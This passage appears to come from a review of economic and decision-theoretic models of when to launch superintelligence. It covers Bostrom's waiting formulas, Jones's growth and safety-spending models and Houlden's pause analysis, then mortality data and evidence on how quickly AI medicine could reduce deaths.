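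Some recent models assume much faster progress than 10% a year. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. It supposes that a 12-month pause would lower this chance to 40%, a relative fall of 47%. If progress continued at that rate, Bostrom's formula would give a wait of 4.8 years, or 6.7 years with the actual death rate. The impersonal formula would give 9.8 years with a background risk of 0.1%.

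The two views recommend much more similar waits when research works quickly. The waits differ by 28 years at 10% a year, but at 47% they differ by five years with Bostrom's death rate and three with the actual one. However, the first year of research may solve the easiest problems, so later years may achieve less. Bostrom's later models allow for such changes of pace.

Gan also includes a danger that the two simple models leave out. AI systems already in use can cause a catastrophe during a pause. If they added 0.1% a year to an existing background risk of 0.1%, the best wait on the impersonal view would fall from 29 years to about 22. This assumes that a successful launch would remove the danger from the older systems, and that safety research wouldn't reduce it sooner.

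### An error in the table of waits

The reader who tested the effect of generosity first rebuilt Bostrom's table and found one wrong entry. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, Bostrom lists a wait of 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4. The number was probably copied by mistake from the entry beside it, for a starting risk of 80%, where 14.3 is correct. The error doesn't affect the model or the other waits, but it understates the wait for a very dangerous, slowly improving technology by more than half.

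### Whether the launch date would ever arrive

One of Bostrom's readers worried that each new calculation would give the same wait again, so that the launch would never come.

The formula sets a threshold level of risk, not a number of years, so the remaining wait shrinks as the risk falls. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the recommended wait is 9.4 years. After one year the risk is 45% and the remaining wait is 8.4 years. After nine years the remaining wait is about four months. Some people will have died by then and others will have been born, but the basic model gives everyone the same death rate, so the threshold stays at 18.6% and the risk eventually falls to it.

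With real death rates, the replacement of the old by the young delays the launch somewhat. People planning today, who count only themselves, might choose a launch in nine or ten years. By then the population would include children born in the meantime, and its death rate might still be about 0.76%. The people deciding then would prefer to wait until the risk had fallen to 6.1%. The launch would still happen, but a little less than two years later than the original planners wanted.

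If safety research stalls, the formula favors launching over endless delay. Suppose progress stops for good when the risk is 30%. On the person-affecting view, the highest acceptable risk rises to 97%, so people should launch immediately. On the impersonal view, even a 1% chance of success is enough to justify launching, because any constant background risk will eventually wipe out a humanity that never launches. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average without launching, but the formula gives those years no value. It is therefore a poor guide for anyone who values them or thinks research might resume.

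If ordinary medicine keeps lowering the death rate *m*₀, the launch threshold keeps falling too, and the launch date can move later. If people could already expect to live 1,400 years, *m*₀ would equal *m*₁ and the threshold would be zero. In the basic model, where the only benefit is a longer life, they should then never launch while any risk remained, because superintelligence would not lengthen their lives. Bostrom notes that if a launch would also make life much better, people who discount the future could still do best to launch eventually.

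People might also delay for reasons that no formula supports. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. A constant discount rate could explain the hesitation only if it were around 50% a minute, which would be absurd in any other context. A government could likewise decide each year that the next year would be a better time to launch, even after the risk had fallen below the level it had planned to accept.

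## Models with time discounting, risk aversion and economic growth

The basic model values a year of life in the year 3000 as much as a year of life now. It assumes that a successful launch makes life longer but no better, and it treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Many people would reject at least one of these assumptions. Bostrom adds impatience, a better life and risk aversion in turn, still counting only people alive now. Economists have built other models in which AI makes people richer as well as longer-lived. These models usually count people not yet born too.

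### Impatience

At a discount rate of 3%, which Bostrom treats as medium, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5% of a year today. The rate stands for pure impatience. It leaves out people's chance of dying before they can enjoy a benefit, because the death rate already covers that. With a discount rate *s*, the launch threshold becomes

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *s* + *r*).

If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lowers the threshold from 18.6% to 15.1%. The optimal delay increases from eight months to 2.6 years if the risk starts at 20%, and from 9.4 years to 11.3 if it starts at 50%.

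Impatient people wait longer because most of the benefit of a launch is far in the future. Discounted at 3%, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years, and the 40 years they would have anyway are worth 18. A successful launch therefore makes their future less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times as valuable. If they had to choose between launching today and never launching, they should refuse any risk above 44%, whereas without discounting they would accept up to 97%. Longer lives would hardly change this, since even an endless life is worth only 33.3 years at this rate.

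Discounting lengthens the wait most when safety improves slowly. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, people who don't discount should launch at once, but people who discount at 3% should wait 29 years. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 0.1% a year, people who discount at 3% should wait 825 years. By then, at the model's death rate, only about nine people who are alive today would be left, so for people alive today this amounts to never launching.

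Three percent is a high rate for pure impatience. Governments use similar rates, but partly because they expect people to be richer later. At 1.5%, the 2.6-year wait would shrink to 1.7 years.

Discounting has the opposite effect on total utilitarians, making them willing to launch sooner. In the simple impersonal model, where only background extinction risk limits the wait, the risk threshold for immediate launch becomes (*d* + *s*) / (*d* + *s* + *r*). With a background risk of 0.1% a year, a 3% discount rate raises the threshold from about 1% to 23%. Facing a 20% risk, a total utilitarian who discounts at 3% would launch immediately, while living people with the same discount rate would wait 2.6 years. The total utilitarian wants a vast civilization to begin sooner, whereas living people in this version of the model gain only extra years at the end of their lives.

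### A better life after launch

People may also want superintelligence because it could make each year of life better. Bostrom supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good and keeps the 3% discount rate. The threshold rises to about 25%, so people facing a 20% risk should again launch immediately. From a starting risk of 50%, the best wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7.

If superintelligence would also improve quality of life, time discounting can favor launching sooner instead of later, because waiting postpones the improvement. Bostrom says this reversal requires a sufficiently large improvement. In his formula, about 23% is enough when safety progress is 10% a year. If superintelligence is expected to make life 25% better, the best launch date is therefore earlier at a 3% discount rate than at zero.

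His formula for this case, in the appendix to the paper, can be split into two parts:

*p*\* = *L* × (*m*₀ + *s*) / (*m*₀ + *s* + *r*).

Here *L*, the highest risk worth taking if the only alternative were never to launch, depends on how much better and longer life would be. The fraction depends on how quickly safety improves compared with how much people lose by waiting. When life after launch is twice as good, *L* is 72% and the fraction is 34%, which gives the threshold of 25%. When life is ten times as good, *L* is 94% and the threshold is 32%.

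Since *L* can't exceed 100%, the threshold can't exceed 34%, however good life after a successful launch would be. Even people who care only about reaching that life want the best chance of reaching it. At a risk of 40%, each year of waiting raises their chance of a successful launch by about 4.2 percentage points, while deaths and impatience offset the equivalent of 3.3 points. A better life increases the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so waiting remains the better choice.

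These results use the model's death rate of 2.5% a year. At the actual rate of 0.76%, the threshold for a life twice as good falls to about 16%. People facing a 20% risk should then wait 2.4 years, or 13.5 years if life would be longer but no better.

### Risk aversion about years of life

Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately, even though it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. A model can include this reluctance by making each extra year worth less than the one before. Bostrom assumes that the value of *x* remaining years, after adjusting for quality and discounting, is proportional to *x*^0.74. He takes the exponent from health economics, where estimates typically lie between 0.65 and 0.85.

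The table adds his assumptions one after another. Except in the last column, safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait from 50% if risk falls only 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| Life after launch also twice as good | None | 6.7 years | None |
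| Risk aversion added | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Risk aversion lengthens the waits somewhat, but the risks at launch remain high. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people launch when it reaches 17.9% if it started at 20%, and 20.6% if it started at 50%. If it falls by 50% a year, they launch when it reaches about 4%. If it starts at 80% and falls by only 1% a year, they wait 32 years and then launch at a risk of 58%.

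Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically change the results. But a curvature of 0.26 is mild. Someone with this curvature would turn down the coin toss but would accept a 40% chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling their remaining life, which many people would surely refuse. The estimates also come from research on health care, so applying them to a gain of centuries of life is a large extrapolation.

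The function has the odd side effect of making the first days of remaining life extremely valuable, so dying today is much worse than dying next week. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 0.1% a year, the best plan is to wait three days. This wait results from the shape of the curve near zero, not from safety considerations.

Bostrom also tries a function that caps how much any number of years can be worth. It gives similar waiting times in his main cases but can lead to considerably more caution when the possible gain is very large. Without discounting, the highest acceptable risk in a choice between 1,400 years and 40 years is 97% with no risk aversion, 93% with the power function and 85% with the capped function.

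### Trading extinction risk for wealth

Economists usually apply risk aversion to what people can buy. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. He has long studied how people trade money against years of life.

In Jones's first model, consumption per person grows by 10% a year while society uses advanced AI, about five times the historical US rate. Each year of use also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. When society switches the AI off, the danger ends and consumption stays at the level it has reached. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

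Society should keep using the AI until

*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk,

where *c* is consumption per person, *u*(*c*) is the well-being it brings in a year, and *u*′(*c*) is the extra well-being from a little more consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is about 6, since people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the right side is 10. People should therefore run the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption.

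How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard function,

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the curvature and *ū* is a constant that makes life better than death. When γ is 1, a logarithm replaces the second term, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being.

| Curvature γ | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
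|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

When γ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit. With γ at 2, if a year at today's American standard of living is worth 6 units, a year with infinite wealth is worth only 7, and a gain of one sixth doesn't justify much risk. With γ at 1, well-being has no upper limit, so enough growth can justify almost any gamble.

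The answer is also very sensitive to the level of risk. At a risk of 2% a year, the right side of the equation is 5, which is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on, even if γ is 1.

These curvatures are not comparable with the 0.26 above, which applies to years of life. A curvature of 2 over years of life would make immediate death infinitely bad, so people would never accept any risk of it. Jones applies diminishing returns only to consumption and, apart from discounting, values a second year of life at a fixed standard of living as much as the first.

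### When AI also lowers the death rate

AI that could speed up growth so much might also cure diseases. In Jones's second model, society chooses once between using AI, with a one-time risk of extinction, and never using it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting in each case.

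| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a curvature of 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of at most 7.1%. If the economy would not otherwise grow, the limit would be 14%. Ordinary growth halves it because people who turn down the AI will still get richer.

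Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years, has a much larger effect. After discounting, it makes the future a third more valuable, which justifies a 25% risk of extinction even if nobody becomes richer. Jones writes that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk. As people get richer, they benefit less from another dollar, but at least as much from another year of life.

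This explains most of the gap between his cautious results and the 97% in the person-affecting model. That model makes the same kind of comparison, but with no discounting and a far larger fall in the death rate. Someone who expects AI to bring mainly better goods and services should accept very little extinction risk for it, while someone who expects it to double lifespans has reason to accept much more, at least if the choice is now or never.

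### Whether the unborn count

Jones adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each date, so people born later count, though at a discount. This is total utilitarianism with discounting. But births affect his results only through the gap between the discount rate and the birth rate, and he sets that gap at 1%. A planner who ignored all future births and discounted at 1% would get the same table, so Jones's main figures are consistent with both impersonal and person-affecting views.

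If only existing people counted and they didn't discount at all, his formula would give limits of about 5% for infinite wealth and 52% if the death rate also halved, again at a curvature of 2.

He also tries giving much more weight to later generations. The highest acceptable extinction risk then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings only infinite wealth, because extinction now destroys more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%.

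This is partly because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. He shows that large risks remain acceptable without this assumption. If the same number of people are born every year and each lives twice as long, the population eventually doubles, and a utilitarian who doesn't discount would accept a 50% risk of extinction for that.

The result looks like the opposite of the one in *Astronomical Waste*, which argues that total utilitarians should accept enormous delays for small gains in safety. But in Jones's model, turning down AI today means giving it up forever, so every future generation loses the longer lives it would bring. If people could instead wait 50 years for a safer version, they would lose only the next 50 years of that benefit. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk falls, and that his calculations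 would apply once it could fall no further.

In Jones's model, as in Bostrom's basic model, a 10% chance of extinction counts as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that people who think extinction is worse could accept less risk than his tables allow.

### Adding the option to wait

These limits are much lower if people can wait. Suppose that AI would bring infinite wealth and halve the death rate, that γ is 2, and that Jones's other assumptions hold. If people had to choose between launching AI now and never, they should accept a risk of up to 30%. If they can wait, and safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, they should wait until it is about 5%. Starting from 20%, that takes between 12 and 13 years. Waiting loses little in his model, because only 1% of people die each year and the discount rate adds only another 1%.

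*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended the first model in this direction. Houlden's first change was to let the economy grow by 2% a year without AI. The best period of AI use fell most in one case, from 37 years to 15. In another, it became best never to use the AI, because people could get much of the wealth safely.

Houlden then tested a six-month pause that cuts the yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI would bring 30% growth. The pause was worthwhile only when curvature was low and either people discounted the future little or the pause achieved the larger cut. It raised the value of the future by 3.3% in the most favorable case and lowered it by around 0.4% in some others. With high curvature, people would use the AI only briefly, so a pause could do little to reduce their total risk.

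When people could choose the length of the pause, the calculated best length was five years in some cases and 13 years in others. A five-year pause would cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause would cut it to 0.27%. In August 2025, Houlden added a correction explaining that the original code had sometimes stopped at a choice that was better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the published table misses.

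These exercises keep the population constant forever. Newborns replace people who die, so people not yet born count, but extinction doesn't prevent any population growth. The exercises also leave out the lives that AI might save, and including them would weaken the case for a pause.

### Paying for safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes AI's arrival as given and asks how much of national income people should spend on making it safer. In his main case, people are entirely selfish and give no weight to future generations.

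US agencies value a life at about $10 million when evaluating safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US income per person. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's income in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He warns against relying on the comparison, since there is little evidence that 4% was the right amount.

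Suppose that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of the next decade, that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending one year's national income would remove half of the removable part. People should then spend 15.8% of their income every year for ten years, which is about $13,000 per person per year in the United States. This would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

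If the initial risk were 0.5%, they should spend 8.3%. If they cared about one future generation as large as the present population, as well as themselves, they should spend 29.5%.

Because the inputs are guesses, Jones ran the model ten million times with different values, including risks between zero and 2%. Optimal spending from a selfish viewpoint averaged 8.1% of income. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, where the risk was tiny or spending could do little to reduce it. The weakest input is the effect of spending on risk, because nobody has evidence on what such sums would achieve.

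On a person-affecting view, spending money is a much better way to reduce risk than delaying superintelligence. In the main case, people would give up almost a sixth of their income for a decade to remove a third of a percentage point of risk. If superintelligence would prevent every death, the same reduction would justify a delay of only about five months. But some safety work takes time however much people spend on it, and a selfish population that had already spent all it wanted to might still prefer a short delay.

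### Growing out of danger

Faster growth could also make humanity safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in 2020 and developed it with Philip Trammell in 2024. In Jones's summary, humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build extremely dangerous technology but not yet rich enough to spend what it should on protection. As people get richer, they gain less from further consumption and more from staying alive, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Faster growth would get them through the dangerous period sooner.

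Suppose humanity faces a 0.2% extinction risk each year until it is rich enough to remove the danger, which will take a century. The total risk is about 18%. If faster growth halves the period to 50 years but raises the yearly risk to 0.3%, the total falls to 14%. With a yearly risk of 0.4%, the total is about 18% again, so faster growth has no benefit.

The argument works for dangers that persist throughout the period, such as nuclear war. It works less well for superintelligence if most of the danger comes from the launch itself, since launching sooner doesn't reduce that danger. If richer societies take more care, it might be better to get rich by other means first and launch later. The argument would support an early launch mainly if superintelligence were the only quick way to escape other serious dangers, as in the impersonal model with a high background risk.

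The benefit in this argument is a better chance that humanity survives in the long run, which matters most to people who give weight to later generations. People alive today might not live to see the end of a dangerous century. They would still benefit from a lower yearly risk, but they would gain little from a shorter period of danger if it still ended after their deaths.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) in *The Economics of p(doom)* also weigh the benefits of AI against existential catastrophe and review earlier work on the subject, much of it from outside economics.

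### Where the models part ways

| Model | Whose welfare counts | What AI brings | Can people wait for a safer launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | People alive now | Longer and better lives | Yes |
| Jones on growth | Everyone, including people born later, with discounting | Wealth, and in some cases longer lives | No |
| Houlden | A constant population, including replacements for those who die | Wealth | Yes |
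| Jones on spending | People alive now, plus one future generation in some cases | Rising income, whatever people decide | No, but they can pay for safety |
| Aschenbrenner and Trammell | Later generations as well, through long-run survival | Not specific to AI; growth pays for safety | They choose how fast to grow |

In these models, people should accept a large extinction risk for wealth alone only if the value of extra wealth falls slowly as they get richer, as it does when γ is close to 1. Jones finds that case unappealing because it implies that people should take any risk short of certain extinction for infinite wealth. Most other economists also assume that the value of extra wealth falls faster.

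In these models, safety research is also worth more when it works quickly, even to people who care only about themselves. If people can delay superintelligence, rapid safety progress leads them to wait until the risk is much lower. Large safety budgets are justified in the models that include spending, provided the money reduces the risk effectively.

Counting the unborn matters less in these models than in *Astronomical Waste*, because discounting removes most of the distant future's value. Assumptions about death rates and safety progress matter more. Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk about sixfold at a curvature of 2, and letting people wait for safety to improve by 10% a year cuts it by roughly the same factor. Both assumptions concern questions of fact, the first about how many deaths AI could prevent and how soon, and the second about how much safer a delay would make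 it.

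## Data on deaths and on how fast AI could prevent them

Bostrom's figure for deaths while waiting, about 62 million a year, is close to the official estimates. GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators (2025) estimate in *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* that 60.1 million people died in 2023. Their estimate is part of the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), an international project that tracks death and illness worldwide. INED's table of United Nations figures for 2026 lists a population of 8.30 billion and 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people, or about 64 million deaths that year.

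The number of deaths a year has grown by 35% since 1950 because there are more people and more of them are old, although the age-adjusted death rate has fallen by two-thirds. If this continues, more people will die during a one-year delay in the 2040s than during one today.

About 4.7 million of the people who died in 2023 were under five. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025) reports that the average age at death was 63 that year, up from 47 in 1990. In rich countries the average was 81 for women and 75 for men. In sub-Saharan Africa it was 38 for women and 36 for men, partly because the population there is so young. The United Nations expects that by the late 2050s more than half of all deaths will be of people aged 80 or over, up from 17% in 1995.

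### What people die of

The shares below are for 2023 and come from Our World in Data's *Causes of Death*, which uses the GBD estimates.

| Cause | Share of deaths | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 32% | 19 million |
| Cancer | 18% | 11 million |
| Other noncommunicable diseases | 25% | 15 million |
| Infectious diseases | 14% | 8 million |
| Maternal, newborn and nutritional causes | 4% | 2 million |
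| Accidents, suicide and violence | 7% | 4 million |

The number of these deaths that are due to ageing depends on how "due to ageing" is defined. Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases*, used an algorithm to sort 304 diseases and injuries by the ages at which they do the most harm. The harm from one group, which includes coronary heart disease, type 2 diabetes and dementia, keeps rising with age. This group accounts for most of the risk of death. Its share of the world's disease burden, which combines years lost to early death with years spent in poor health, has risen from about a quarter in 1990 to just over two-fifths.

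The group's share of deaths is larger than its share of the burden because a child who dies loses many more years than an old person does. A reasonable guess is that the group accounts for about two-thirds of all deaths. It is hard to decide which diseases belong in the group, since some infections kill mainly old people and some cancers become less common late in life.

Even in low-income countries, a baby born today can expect to lose slightly more healthy life to ageing-related diseases than to the diseases of infancy. So treatments for ageing would matter in poor countries too, if people there could get them.

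### Why curing one disease adds so few years

Researchers can estimate how much a cure would extend life by removing one cause of death from a population's actual death rates and recalculating life expectancy. *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy* does this for cancer in Japan in 1995. *Analysis of death causes of residents in poverty-stricken Areas in 2020* does it for several causes in Liangshan, a prefecture in southwestern China. Ashwin and colleagues removed whole groups of diseases from the world's death rates.

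| Cause removed | Population | Years added to life expectancy at birth |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Japan, 1995 | 3.8 for men, 2.8 for women |
| Cancer | Liangshan, 2020 | 1.8 |
| Heart disease | Liangshan, 2020 | 2.8 |
| Respiratory disease | Liangshan, 2020 | 2.7 |
| All diseases of infancy | World, 2023 | 3.3 |
| All ageing-related diseases | World, 2023 | 17.4 |

A complete cure for cancer would save millions of people a year, but most of them would be old, and many would soon die of something else. An adult's yearly risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. The risk from some causes rises much faster. In France in 1999, people in their early sixties were almost 440 times as likely to die of respiratory disease as people in their early twenties.

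This doubling severely limits how much cures can lengthen life. If medicine halved the risk of death from every cause at every age, a 70-year-old would face the risk that a 62-year-old faces now, and people would live about eight years longer. If it removed 99% of the risk at every age and the remainder still doubled every eight years, they would live about 53 years longer. To reach the 1,400 years in Bostrom's models, medicine would have to stop the doubling, which means halting or reversing ageing.

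Ashwin and colleagues estimate that ending every ageing-related disease would raise world life expectancy only to about 91, because old people would still die of infections, injuries and other causes that the algorithm placed in different groups. This estimate assumes that people's bodies would keep ageing. Rejuvenation could raise life expectancy further, since someone whose body had become young again would also resist many of those other causes.

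They also found that partly reducing ageing-related diseases would bring disproportionately small benefits. By 2050, eliminating these diseases would improve the world's health about six times as much as reducing them by a quarter, because each reduction leaves more old people alive to benefit from the next. Early medical gains from AI could therefore be modest even if later ones were very large.

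### Doubling lifespans, or a ceiling near today's

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei forecasts that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years, possibly doubling the human lifespan to about 150. He notes that life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, so another doubling would be "on trend".

But most of the earlier doubling came from keeping children and younger adults alive, and medicine can't repeat that gain. World life expectancy rose from 58 in 1973 to 73 in 2023, or about three years a decade. A century of progress at that pace would add 30 years and bring it to a little over 100, which is well short of 150 and far below 1,400.

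The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues doubt even much smaller gains. Their 2024 paper in *Nature Aging* examined countries with long life expectancies from 1990 to 2019. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), average lifespan increased over that period but maximum lifespan did not. Improvements in life expectancy also slowed. The researchers thought that at most 15% of women and 5% of men were likely to reach 100, according to sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*. They concluded that radical life extension was implausible in this century unless medicine could markedly slow biological ageing.

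*Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports that the paper caused a stir among people who hope for much longer lives. The paper's conclusion doesn't rule such lives out. According to TIME, Olshansky thinks that clean water, vaccines and better treatments are approaching their full effect, and that further large gains will need new ways of manipulating ageing. Amodei expects AI to find such ways. Data from 1990 to 2019 can't show that he is wrong, because nobody had AI of that kind, but they do show that faster progress of the familiar sort would not be enough for large further gains.

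Whether superintelligence would slow ageing or only cure the diseases of old age matters more for the timing of a launch than the exact number of deaths. If it only cured the diseases, people with 40 years left to live might have about 57 instead. In a choice between launching now and never launching, they should accept a risk of up to about 30%, rather than 97%.

### What AI has done in medicine so far

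The strongest results are in diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its system MAI-DxO in *Science*, and it describes the study in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the scores were 80% and 47%.

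That is a large advantage, but a correct diagnosis saves a life only if there is a treatment and the patient can get it. Many people who die of heart disease, cancer or dementia already know what is wrong with them. Better diagnosis would save some of them by catching the disease earlier, but it wouldn't slow their ageing.

New drugs could do more, but the evidence for them is more limited. In 2025 Insilico Medicine reported a trial of rentosertib in *Nature Medicine*. The company had used AI to choose the drug's biological target and design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within a few years. Researchers in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity, while the 17 on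 the placebo lost an average of 20.

This was a phase 2a trial, an early test meant mainly to check safety. The results were encouraging, but the trial was far too small and short to show whether the drug kept anyone alive. Although AI had helped to find the molecule, patients still had to take it for three months before anyone knew how they were doing.

### Trials, approval and delivery

A new drug usually spends six years or more in human trials and regulatory review, and about nine in ten that enter trials fail. Better AI could reduce the failures by choosing better drugs. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. A drug with twice the effect does need roughly a quarter as many patients. But long-term side effects take just as long to appear, no matter how many patients are in the trial.

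Treatments for ageing are especially hard to test. Confirming directly that a drug lets people live to 200 would take more than a century. Until then, doctors would have to rely on indirect signs, such as restored organ function or fewer illnesses among 80-year-olds. They might reasonably give the drug to dying patients on that evidence, but they could not know that it would extend life to 200.

After approval, a treatment still has to reach people. The first measles vaccine came into use in 1963, but measles still caused 3.5% of the world's disease burden in 1990. By 2023 its share had fallen to 0.45%. Effective drug combinations for HIV became available in 1996, but ten years later most Africans who needed them still did not have them.

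Tuberculosis, diarrheal diseases, HIV and malaria together killed about 3.6 million people in 2023, although doctors can already prevent or treat most cases of all four. Our World in Data similarly notes that many young children die for lack of vaccines, rehydration or basic newborn care. Superintelligence might make care cheaper or help governments deliver it, but these patients mainly need care that already exists.

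### How many deaths a year's delay would cause

Suppose that every medical benefit of superintelligence arrives one year later because the launch does. Then

deaths caused by the delay ≈ yearly deaths × share of deaths that the treatments eventually prevent.

The time treatments take to reach people doesn't appear in this formula because it affects when the additional deaths happen, not how many there are. For example, treatments from a 2030 launch might start to save lives after 2040 and spread steadily until they prevent half of all deaths by 2060. The share of deaths prevented would then rise by 2.5 percentage points a year. Moving the launch to 2031 would make that share 2.5 points lower in each year from 2041 to 2060. With 62 million deaths a year, that is 1.55 million additional deaths in each of those 20 years, or 31 million in all, none of them during 2030.

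| What the treatments eventually prevent | Deaths caused by a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| Every death | 62 million |
| All deaths from noncommunicable diseases | 47 million |
| Half of all deaths | 31 million |
| Deaths from heart disease and cancer, but only for half of patients | 16 million |

A long lag does weaken the case for speed in other ways. Ordinary medicine has more time to catch up, and if it does, delaying superintelligence does less harm. Some people who would die in the 2050s have not been born yet, so a view that counts only people alive now leaves them out. Impatient people care less about deaths decades away.

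Preventing a death also means postponing it, and the length of the postponement matters. If superintelligence ended all ageing-related diseases but not ageing, the average gain would be 17.4 years per person. A year's delay would lose roughly

62 million × 17.4 years ≈ 1.1 billion years of life.

Each percentage point of extinction risk would lose, in expectation, 1% of 8.2 billion lives with about 57 years left each, or 4.7 billion years of life. If superintelligence brings cures but not rejuvenation, removing that point would justify a delay of a little over four years, about three times the 16 months justified if superintelligence prevents every death. The estimate is rough because today's population is younger than the calculation assumes, but someone who expects only cures should still be much more willing to wait.

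### Saving the living without superintelligence

People would also have less reason to hurry if they could survive the wait by other means. Ordinary longevity medicine, perhaps with help from specialized AI, might slow ageing. Bostrom tests an extreme case in which the yearly death rate drops from 2.5% to 0.07% as soon as a superintelligence is ready. The lower rate is the one he expects after a successful launch.

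For these cases he uses a model in which safety progress slows over time. Once the system exists, the catastrophe probability falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for one year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The model also includes mild risk aversion and a better life after launch. The table gives the best pause if the system is ready today.

| Death rate during the pause | Discount rate | Pause if risk starts at 20% | Pause if risk starts at 50% | Pause if risk starts at 80% |
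|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, as in his other models | 3% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 0.07% | 3% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18 years |
| 0.07% | 1.5% | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |
| 5% | 3% | 7 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

Many of the pauses end after 1.3 or 6.3 years because safety progress slows down at those points. At the higher discount rate, impatience for a better life keeps the pauses fairly short even when hardly anyone is dying. At the lower rate of 1.5%, the pauses are much longer.

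The pauses are also shorter if the system is years away, since safety work lowers the risk in the meantime. With a starting risk of 50% and ten years of 5% annual safety progress before the system is ready, the best pause is 1.3 years at the ordinary death rate. At the low death rate, it is 1.5 years with 3% discounting and 6.3 years with 1.5% discounting.

The last row of the table covers a world that becomes more dangerous. Bostrom thinks that if the death rate changes sharply just before superintelligence, it is more likely to rise than to fall. AI systems could spread the ability to make biological weapons or help start a major war, while new medicines would take years to reach most patients. His view is plausible for the first year or two, but a pause of 10 or 20 years would give new medicines time to reduce deaths.

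A reader's complaint that Bostrom never estimates the chance of a medical breakthrough is serious, because even a moderate chance has a large effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that within ten years medicine will let people live for 1,400 years without superintelligence. About 92% of people alive today would survive until then. Average life expectancy without a launch would be about 670 years instead of 40, and if the only choice were to launch now or never, the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to 52%. With a 10% chance of a breakthrough, it would fall to 88%.

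Nothing in the record of longevity medicine supports a figure as high as 50%. Technical progress has been slow, and spending more money might not speed it up quickly. But the same evidence counts against expecting superintelligence to extend lives to 1,400 years soon after launch. Anyone who thinks AI could achieve this has some reason to expect progress during a pause too, from systems that are powerful but short of superintelligence.

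Cryonics is a form of brain preservation in which technicians cool a dead person's body or brain to a very low temperature, in the hope that future technology can repair it and revive the person. Nobody has ever revived a person this way. Some people think current methods may already preserve enough of the brain for revival, but hardly anyone signs up. Cryonics is expensive and unfamiliar, and a revived person might find everyone they knew was gone.

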